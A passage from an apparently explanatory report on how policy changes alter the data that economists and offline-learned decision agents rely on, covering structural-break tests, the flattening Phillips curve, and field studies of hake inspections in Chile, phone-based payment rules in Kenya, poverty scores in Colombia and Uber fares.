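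But Rudebusch left constant terms out of his equations, which he acknowledged excluded an obvious effect of the kind Lucas described. In the earlier Phillips curve example, higher average inflation moved the line down without changing its slope, so comparing slopes would not reveal the shift. Rudebusch's result therefore concerns how the economy responds to shocks, not the average level of output or inflation.

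Rudebusch also argued that the tests cannot be too weak, because they detect breaks in the Fed's rule and in several other models. Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, show why this does not follow. In their simulated economy, the central bank at first raises its rate by much less than the rise in inflation, so borrowing becomes cheaper in real terms as inflation rises, and inflation has no firm anchor. The bank then switches to raising its rate by 1.5 points for each point of inflation. Rudebusch had excluded this kind of switch because his method required a stable economy under both rules, so he raised the early responses above 1.

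The switch changes the size of the errors as well as the coefficients. In the inflation equation, the typical error falls from 1.55 under the old rule to 0.65 under the new one. The Chow test assumes that errors are equally large in both periods, so the noise of the first period can hide a difference that the second would reveal. Lubik and Surico compared it with a version that gives each period its own error variance. Their simulated samples had 82 and 61 quarters, similar to the American data on either side of the change, and both tests had a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. The table gives the share of simulations in which each test detected a break:

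| Equation | Usual test | Corrected test | Corrected test, 150 quarters per regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank's interest rate | 91% | 94% | 99% |
| Inflation | 9% | 45% | 78% |
| Output | 3% | 17% | 12% |

The usual test nearly always detects the change in policy but rarely detects its effect on inflation and output. An analyst following the three steps would wrongly conclude that policy in this economy had changed but behaviour had not. Even the corrected test usually misses the break in the output equation. Its advantage over the usual test is also smaller if the bank responds strongly under both rules. When the response rises from 1.5 to 2.5, the corrected test detects the break in the inflation equation 23 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for the usual test.

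Lubik and Surico then applied both tests to American data from 1960 to 2005. The usual test found no break in the inflation and output equations, but the corrected one found breaks in both, as well as in the Fed's rule. They estimated that the rule changed in the third quarter of 1980, the inflation equation in the second quarter of 1981 and the output equation in the second quarter of 1983. One would expect this order if people took time to respond, but the estimated dates are probably not precise enough to establish it. Something other than policy could also have shifted the equations in those years. Still, the earlier finding of stability looks much less secure, because it depended partly on an assumption about the errors that does not hold in the data.

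### The flatter Phillips curve

In many countries, inflation has responded less to unemployment and output in recent decades than it once did. Some economists have concluded that the Phillips curve is now nearly flat, or dead. Vansteenberghe reports that Michael McLeay and Silvana Tenreyro argued in 2020 that successful monetary policy alone can make the curve look flat in the data, even if the way firms set prices has not changed.

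A small example shows how. Suppose that inflation, measured from its target, is

π = 0.5x + u

where x is the output gap and u is a cost shock, such as an increase in energy prices. At first the central bank does nothing, and x varies only because of demand shocks with a variance of 4. The cost shocks have a variance of 1 and are unrelated to demand. A regression of inflation on the output gap then finds the true slope of 0.5.

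Now the bank offsets half of every demand shock. It also lowers output by half a point whenever a cost shock adds a point to inflation. The output gap becomes x = 0.5d − 0.5u, where d is the demand shock. Its variance is 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.25, and its covariance with u is −0.5. The regression now gives

0.5 − 0.5/1.25 = 0.1

The bank's response to cost shocks has lowered output when inflation is high, which cancels most of the positive relation. If the bank offset demand shocks completely, only cost shocks would remain, and the fitted slope would be −1.5.

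| Central bank's policy | True slope | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Offsets half of each demand shock and leans against cost shocks | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Offsets demand shocks fully and leans against cost shocks | 0.5 | −1.5 |

A government that trusted the fitted slope of 0.1 would expect 2 points of extra output to raise inflation by only 0.2 points, when it would actually raise it by a full point. The mistake differs from the one in Lucas's model, because people here behave exactly as before. It is closer to Haavelmo's market for wheat, where the fitted relation combined the behaviour of two groups and changed when one of them did. As in Lucas's model, though, a relation that fits well gives the wrong forecast when the policy changes.

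McLeay and Tenreyro show that policy could have hidden the slope, but not how much of the observed flattening this explains. Economists can investigate this by comparing regions within a country. The regions share one central bank, which cannot offset a slump in a single region, so regional data may still show how prices respond to demand. But this gives a regional slope, and economists need a complete model of the economy to turn it into a national one. Vansteenberghe finds the same trade-off throughout seventy years of estimates, with each more credible method measuring something narrower.

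As of October 2026, Vansteenberghe takes no side on whether the Phillips curve has disappeared. He argues that estimating the curve requires knowing the policy rule, and vice versa. Methods that remain valid with weak data sometimes give a very wide range of values instead of a single number. For one measure of how rarely firms change their prices, the confidence interval has no upper limit. He therefore recommends reporting ranges and signs, and choosing policies that work across the range.

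He also describes a limit that more historical data cannot remove. In standard models, inflation stays stable partly because of what the central bank would do if inflation started to run away. If people believe in that response, inflation does not run away, and the response never appears in the record. Similarly, the log of a well-guarded vault like Fort Knox contains no example of what the guards do to robbers.

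### Uncertainty sets and past changes of policy

Rudebusch's simulations also show whether a margin for sampling error would have covered changes of the size the Fed made. One of his summary figures is the sum of the coefficients on past inflation, which measures how long inflation persists after a shock. Suppose an agent fits the inflation equation to 30 years of data under the early rule and allows for the usual 95 per cent interval. The table uses the pair of rules with the largest change in the response to inflation:

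| How much expectations matter | Average estimate, early rule | Agent's interval | Average estimate, later rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modestly | 0.99 | 0.93 to 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Strongly | 0.90 | 0.80 to 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Extremely | 0.32 | 0.03 to 0.61 | 0.23 |

The interval contains the later value in two of the three economies. Across all three pairs of rules, it does so in seven of nine cases, and in an eighth the later value lies at the edge. An ordinary margin would therefore often have been wide enough for persistence, but a set that covers persistence may still miss a change in average inflation.

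This protection comes from having little data, since thirty years contain only 120 quarters. With a hundred times as many records, the intervals would be a tenth as wide, and if the estimates moved by the same amounts, the agent would exclude nearly all of the later values. An online shop or a social network can collect that many records in a day. The modest shifts in economic history are therefore less reassuring for an agent with that much data than for a central bank.

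An agent could also test its own records for signs that violations respond to policy before it relies on them. Suppose the inspector once cut the inspection rate from 50 to 45 per cent, and the log contains 500 skipped cases from each period. The true violation rate rose from 5 to 6.4 per cent, but a standard test would detect this rise only about 16 per cent of the time. If the test detects nothing and the agent treats the violation rate as fixed, the combined data give an upper limit of about 7.1 per cent. Inspections become worthwhile only at 10 per cent, so the agent stops inspecting and repeats the original mistake. With 5,000 skipped cases from each period, the test would detect the rise about 86 per cent of the time.

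The agent can use the smaller log more safely if it keeps the whole interval for the change in the violation rate instead of just concluding that there was no break. In a typical sample, the interval for the effect of the cut in inspections would run from a fall of 1.5 percentage points to a rise of 4.3. Stopping inspections altogether is a change ten times as large, so if the agent extrapolates the upper end linearly from the old rate of 5 per cent, it has to allow for a violation rate of 48 per cent. Skipping every inspection could then lead to a loss of 4.8, and the policy with the best worst case is to keep inspecting half of all cases.

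Even this wider set would not contain the true violation rate without inspections, which is 60 per cent. The straight line is an assumption, and the real curve becomes steeper as inspections fall. Rudebusch similarly warns, about his own results, that a model that has been roughly stable through past policy changes may not be suitable for judging changes outside that experience.

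## Field experiments and decision rules in use

Unlike a country's record of inflation and interest rates, a field experiment can compare people under a new rule with others who are still under the old one. Researchers have run such experiments, or come close, with market inspections, cash payments, welfare scores and ride fares.

### Fish inspections in Chile

Chile bans catching and selling Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduce. Low- and middle-income Chileans eat hake more than any other fish, and many street vendors ignored the ban. As Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak report in *Slippery Fish* (2022), the national fisheries service let researchers decide where and when its inspectors would look for illegal hake in September 2015. A vendor who was caught lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

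Vendors travel in groups, called circuits, and sell in different markets on fixed days of the week. The researchers assigned 83 of the 106 circuits at random to receive inspections. Inspectors visited 39 of these on a regular schedule and the other 44 on days that changed from week to week. Some circuits had one visit a week and others had two. Mystery shoppers then tried to buy hake about 900 times during the month. The table gives the change in the share of stalls willing to sell hake, compared with control markets.

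| Inspections | Change, percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable day | −19 | 9 |
| Predictable day | −6 | 8 |
| Once a week | −16 | 9 |
| Twice a week | −7 | 10 |

The difference between unpredictable and predictable visits is statistically significant (p = 0.036), but the difference between one and two visits a week could easily be chance (p = 0.28).

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain the results with a model in which a vendor learns from each visit both that visits are common, which discourages her from selling, and where inspectors fail to look, which helps her to sell. In their simulations, a typical vendor gains 1 from selling hake and loses 18 if fined. If she has no way to avoid the fine, she stops selling once she thinks the chance of a visit is above 1/18, or 5.6 per cent. Suppose she then learns to hide the fish well enough to escape 70 per cent of fines,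 and that hiding it reduces her gain to 0.9. She now goes on selling until she thinks the chance of a visit is above 0.9/(18 × 0.3), or 16.7 per cent. Earlier inspections have therefore made later ones much less of a deterrent.

The shoppers saw vendors learning in this way. Some kept hake in a cooler behind the price board. Others put it on ice and claimed to have frozen it in August, before the ban, and inspectors were much less likely to fine them. Many of these vendors told the shoppers that the fish was fresh, and stalls without a freezer were, if anything, more likely to sell "frozen" hake. Hardly any vendors did either at the start of the month, but by the end nearly 70 per cent of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas were hiding it or selling it as frozen.

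An agent that learned from the inspectors' own log would therefore have overestimated the effect of the visits. In markets that received only inspections, open display of fresh hake fell by 18 points, but hake sales of any kind fell by only 13 points, a change not statistically distinguishable from zero. An information campaign that asked consumers not to buy hake reduced sales of any kind by the same 13 points. Vendors had no reason to hide fish from their customers, and the shoppers found no hiding or freezing where the campaign ran alone.

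In the control markets, the share of stalls selling hake fell by 36 percentage points between the first week of September and the rest of the month, almost twice the effect of unpredictable inspections. A before-and-after comparison without these markets would have attributed this fall to the inspections too. Part of the fall may have been a response to inspections nearby, which vendors can hear about. About 4 per cent of vendors in control markets within 10 kilometres of an inspected circuit hid or froze hake, compared with none in control markets further away.

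Unpredictable visits cost more because inspectors have to be on call. Suppose the fisheries service had records only from unpredictable visits, and an agent proposed saving money by always inspecting on the same day. The records would include plenty of visits on that day, so coverage would be adequate. The 95 per cent interval for the effect of visits would run from a fall of 0.8 points to a fall of 37.6. The actual effect of predictable visits, a fall of 6, lies inside that interval, so a pessimistic agent's guarantee would have held. But with ten times as many circuits and the same estimate, the interval would run from a fall of 13.4 to a fall of 25.0 and exclude the actual effect.

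### Payments based on phone use in Kenya

Many lenders in Kenya decide whom to lend to by analysing how applicants use their phones. More than a quarter of Kenyan adults had an outstanding loan of this kind when Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested how people respond to such rules (*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, 2020). Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that paid 1,557 volunteers according to what it inferred about them, such as whether they had a high income.

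The app first recorded phone use during weeks when nobody had a reason to change it. These records represent behaviour under the old rule. They showed, for example, that people with higher incomes made more calls and sent fewer texts. Phone use explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in income and in intelligence test scores, but much more of the variation in a general measure of phone activity.

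In other weeks, the researchers paid randomly chosen people to change one habit at a time, for instance 3 shillings for each text sent. This let them estimate how much effort each change required. In their model, changing a habit by d units costs αd²/2, so a person who gains β per unit changes it by

d = β/α

An ordinary machine learning method produced a rule that paid 0.625 US cents for each call and deducted 0.395 cents for each text. The estimated α was 0.591 for calls and 0.035 for texts, so a typical person who knew the rule should make about one more call a week and send 11 fewer texts. Björkegren and colleagues also fitted a robust rule that allowed for this response. It cut the deduction to 0.107 cents a text, which should lead the person to send only about 3 fewer texts a week. It also added a deduction for texts sent in the evening.

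The researchers then used both rules in practice. They told some people only what the app was trying to infer, and showed others the whole formula with a calculator for working out payments. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in payments, combining the rules for income, intelligence and phone activity. The average payment was about $3.

| | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
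| Weeks without incentives | $3.70 | $3.75 |
| In use, formula secret | $4.00 | $3.80 |
| In use, formula disclosed | $4.93 | $4.31 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23 per cent. The disclosed robust rule had an error only 8 per cent higher than that of the ordinary rule when kept secret. There was a new challenge each week, so people changed their behaviour within days of seeing the formula.

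A margin for sampling error would not have covered the change. If payment errors are roughly normal and each of the 1,557 people counts as one independent observation, the 95 per cent interval around $3.70 reaches only to about $3.83. The $4.00 error under secrecy exceeds this limit but comes from only 230 weekly results, so the rise could be chance. The $4.93 error under disclosure is too high to be chance. By the same rough calculation, the robust rule's advantage under disclosure is about two standard errors, so it is less certain than the harm disclosure did to the ordinary rule.

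The model of the response was only approximately right. It predicted an error of $4.34 for the disclosed ordinary rule, which understated the damage overall, but for the income rule alone it predicted $4.66 when the actual error was $3.87. Still, it predicted the problem before anyone had seen the formula. The researchers could estimate the model because they had paid for small changes in single habits.

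Experiments may not be the only way to get such information. Björkegren and colleagues asked 177 people, including academics, research assistants and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would change their phone use when paid to do so. Their predictions implied costs that were too low but correlated with the experimental estimates at 0.75. An analyst could therefore use expert opinion to judge which parts of a rule people will find easiest to manipulate, and allow a wider margin there.

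### Poverty scores in Colombia

In the 1990s, Colombia began scoring each family from 0 to 100 on its housing, utilities, education, income and other circumstances. Urban families with a score of 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied the scores of about 18 million people from interviews between 1994 and 2003. Municipalities conducted the interviews and processed the answers, but until 1997 local officials did not know the exact scoring formula.

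Some time after July 1997, the central government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, many more families had scores just below the threshold of 47 than just above it, and this gap grew until 2003. The threshold and the formula had stayed the same, and only the officials' knowledge had changed.

Much of the evidence suggests that people who handled the data altered it, although applicants could also lie or hide their possessions. Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers and usually got the same result, so somebody must have altered the answers, not just the final scores. One municipality reported interviewing about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions. Across the country, some 415,000 people had suspiciously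 similar records. Of these, 91 per cent were interviewed after 1997, and 97 per cent scored below the threshold, compared with about half of all people in a 1993 national household survey.

Ordinary economic change does not explain the jump, because separate household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had a reason to cheat, show a smooth distribution around 47. Officials also did not start looking for poor families in different places, since the balance of interviews between poorer and richer neighbourhoods hardly changed.

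With this many records, the sampling margin would have been tiny. If the scores from before 1998 came from two million families and half of them were below the threshold, the 95 per cent margin for this share would be about 0.07 percentage points. If half of the 415,000 suspicious records would have been below 47 anyway, the manipulation moved about 195,000 people across the threshold, or 1.1 per cent of the whole data set. This estimate is rough, because some similar answers may be genuine and other false records may have gone unnoticed, but the true figure would have to be less than a tenth of it to fit within the margin.

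### Drivers' earnings at Uber

People can also undo the expected effect of a rule without trying to deceive anyone. *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate* (Hall, Horton and Knoepfle, 2023) followed Uber's basic service in 36 American cities for 138 weeks, from June 2014 to January 2017. Uber raised or lowered its base fares several times in every city. Drivers receive a share of the fare, so one might expect a 10 per cent fare increase to raise their hourly earnings by about 10 per cent.

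At first it did raise them. But drivers then worked longer hours while passengers took fewer trips, so drivers spent more of their time waiting. After about eight weeks, hourly earnings showed no clear difference from before the increase. Hall and colleagues estimated these long-run effects of a 10 per cent rise in the base fare:

| Outcome | Long-run change |
|---|---|
| Extra charge at busy times ("surge" pricing) | −2% |
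| Share of working time spent with passengers | −7% |
| Passengers' waiting time | −6% |
| Total hours of transport | −2.5% |
| Drivers' hourly earnings | +0.7%, not distinguishable from zero |

The first two rows account for nearly all of the missing gain. Hourly earnings are roughly the base fare times the surge multiplier times the share of time with passengers, and 1.10 × 0.98 × 0.93 is almost exactly 1. An agent that held the last two factors at their old values would have forecast a permanent rise in earnings of nearly 10 per cent, so it would have needed a margin of more than 9 points to cover the result. Most of the changes in the data were fare cuts, after which the process ran in reverse.

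The evidence on causes is weaker here than in Chile or Kenya, because Uber did not choose the cities or dates at random. Its pricing team looked at how busy drivers were before changing fares, and no city in the data kept the same fare throughout. Hall and colleagues therefore compared cities that changed fares at different times, allowing for trends within each city and for shocks that affected every city in the same week. Two of the three researchers worked for Uber and owned shares in it, although their contract gave the company no right to review the manuscript.

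As with the inspector's short trial, an agent that retrained after two weeks would see a clear benefit from the higher fare, but that benefit would be gone after eight weeks. Uber's full record does contain the response to fare changes, because fares had risen and fallen many times in many places.

### Response, drift and missing coverage

In all four cases, the new rule mostly led to situations that were already common in the old records. Inspectors had seen every day of the week, and scores of 45 or 46 were common before 1998. Sending 11 fewer texts a week presumably leaves most phone users within the usual range. A penalty for unfamiliar states and actions would therefore have been small, even though the meaning of familiar observations had changed.

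| | What changed | Time until the response was visible | Would a sampling margin have covered it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | Inspections on a predictable day | Within a month | Yes, but not with ten times the data |
| Kenya | People saw the payment formula | Within a week | No |
| Colombia | Officials learned the scoring formula | Less than 18 months | No |
| Uber | Base fare up 10% | About eight weeks | Only if wider than 9 points |

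People can take longer to respond to a new policy. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak cite a scheme to penalise absent nurses that worked at first but had no effect after 18 months, because health officials had found ways to undermine it.

Each study also needed a different comparison to rule out ordinary drift. The Chile study used control markets, the Kenya study used people who did not know the formula, the Colombia study used separate surveys, and the Uber study used cities that changed fares at other times. An organisation that keeps only its own records under one policy at a time has none of these comparisons. If its results get worse after a policy change, it can't easily tell whether people have responded to the change or conditions have changed for other reasons.

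Companies often test a new policy on a few randomly chosen people, but such a trial can miss the full response. Suppose Uber had raised the pay per trip for 1 per cent of its drivers without changing passengers' fares. Those drivers might have worked longer hours, but this would hardly have affected the number of trips available to each driver, so the trial would have shown a lasting rise in hourly earnings. To observe the full response, Uber would have to change fares for a whole city. In Chile, the researchers randomised whole circuits for a similar reason, but some information still reached nearby markets.

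### Policies learned offline

None of these decision makers used a pessimistic agent. Researchers set the schedules in Chile, officials designed Colombia's formula, and a pricing team chose Uber's fares. The Kenyan rules came from machine learning on old records, but neither the ordinary nor the robust rule used worst-case planning. The four studies therefore contain no example of a deployed pessimistic agent failing, although they show the kind of response that could cause such a failure. They also do not show whether any policy learned offline and put into use in 2025 or 2026 has failed for this reason.

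A convincing report of such a failure would have to give the agent's worst-case forecast from before deployment, so that readers could tell whether the result fell outside the agent's margin. It would also have to show that the old records covered the new policy's actions well and include a comparison group large enough to have its own response. Otherwise, missing coverage or ordinary drift might explain the result.

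Lending shows how hard it can be to separate these causes. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a bank that charges customers more interest if its model rates them as risky. The higher payments make these customers more likely to default. The bank can predict this effect correctly if its model includes the interest rate as an action and its records contain similar customers at different rates. It is harder to predict what happens when customers learn how the model rates them and change their payment habits to get a better rating. A recession would also raise defaults, and all three effects would look alike in the bank's total losses.

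### How typical these cases are

Researchers chose these cases because people had a reason to respond. The Chilean vendors earned money from illegal sales, and Colombian politicians could offer health insurance in return for votes. The organisers of the Kenyan experiment also held focus groups to find the best ways of manipulating each phone habit, then discussed such methods with every participant. They wanted to reproduce what borrowers might eventually discover for themselves, so the first users of a real lending app would probably respond less.

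The average response in these studies is a poor estimate of the response to a typical decision rule, because researchers have less reason to study the many rules that affect people who do not know about them or would gain little by changing their behaviour. Differences within a study may be more useful, because they show what makes a response larger. In Colombia, the jump at the threshold was bigger in municipalities with closely contested elections for mayor, where an extra vote was worth more. It seemed to be smaller where more people read newspapers or belonged to community organisations, which would make cheating riskier.
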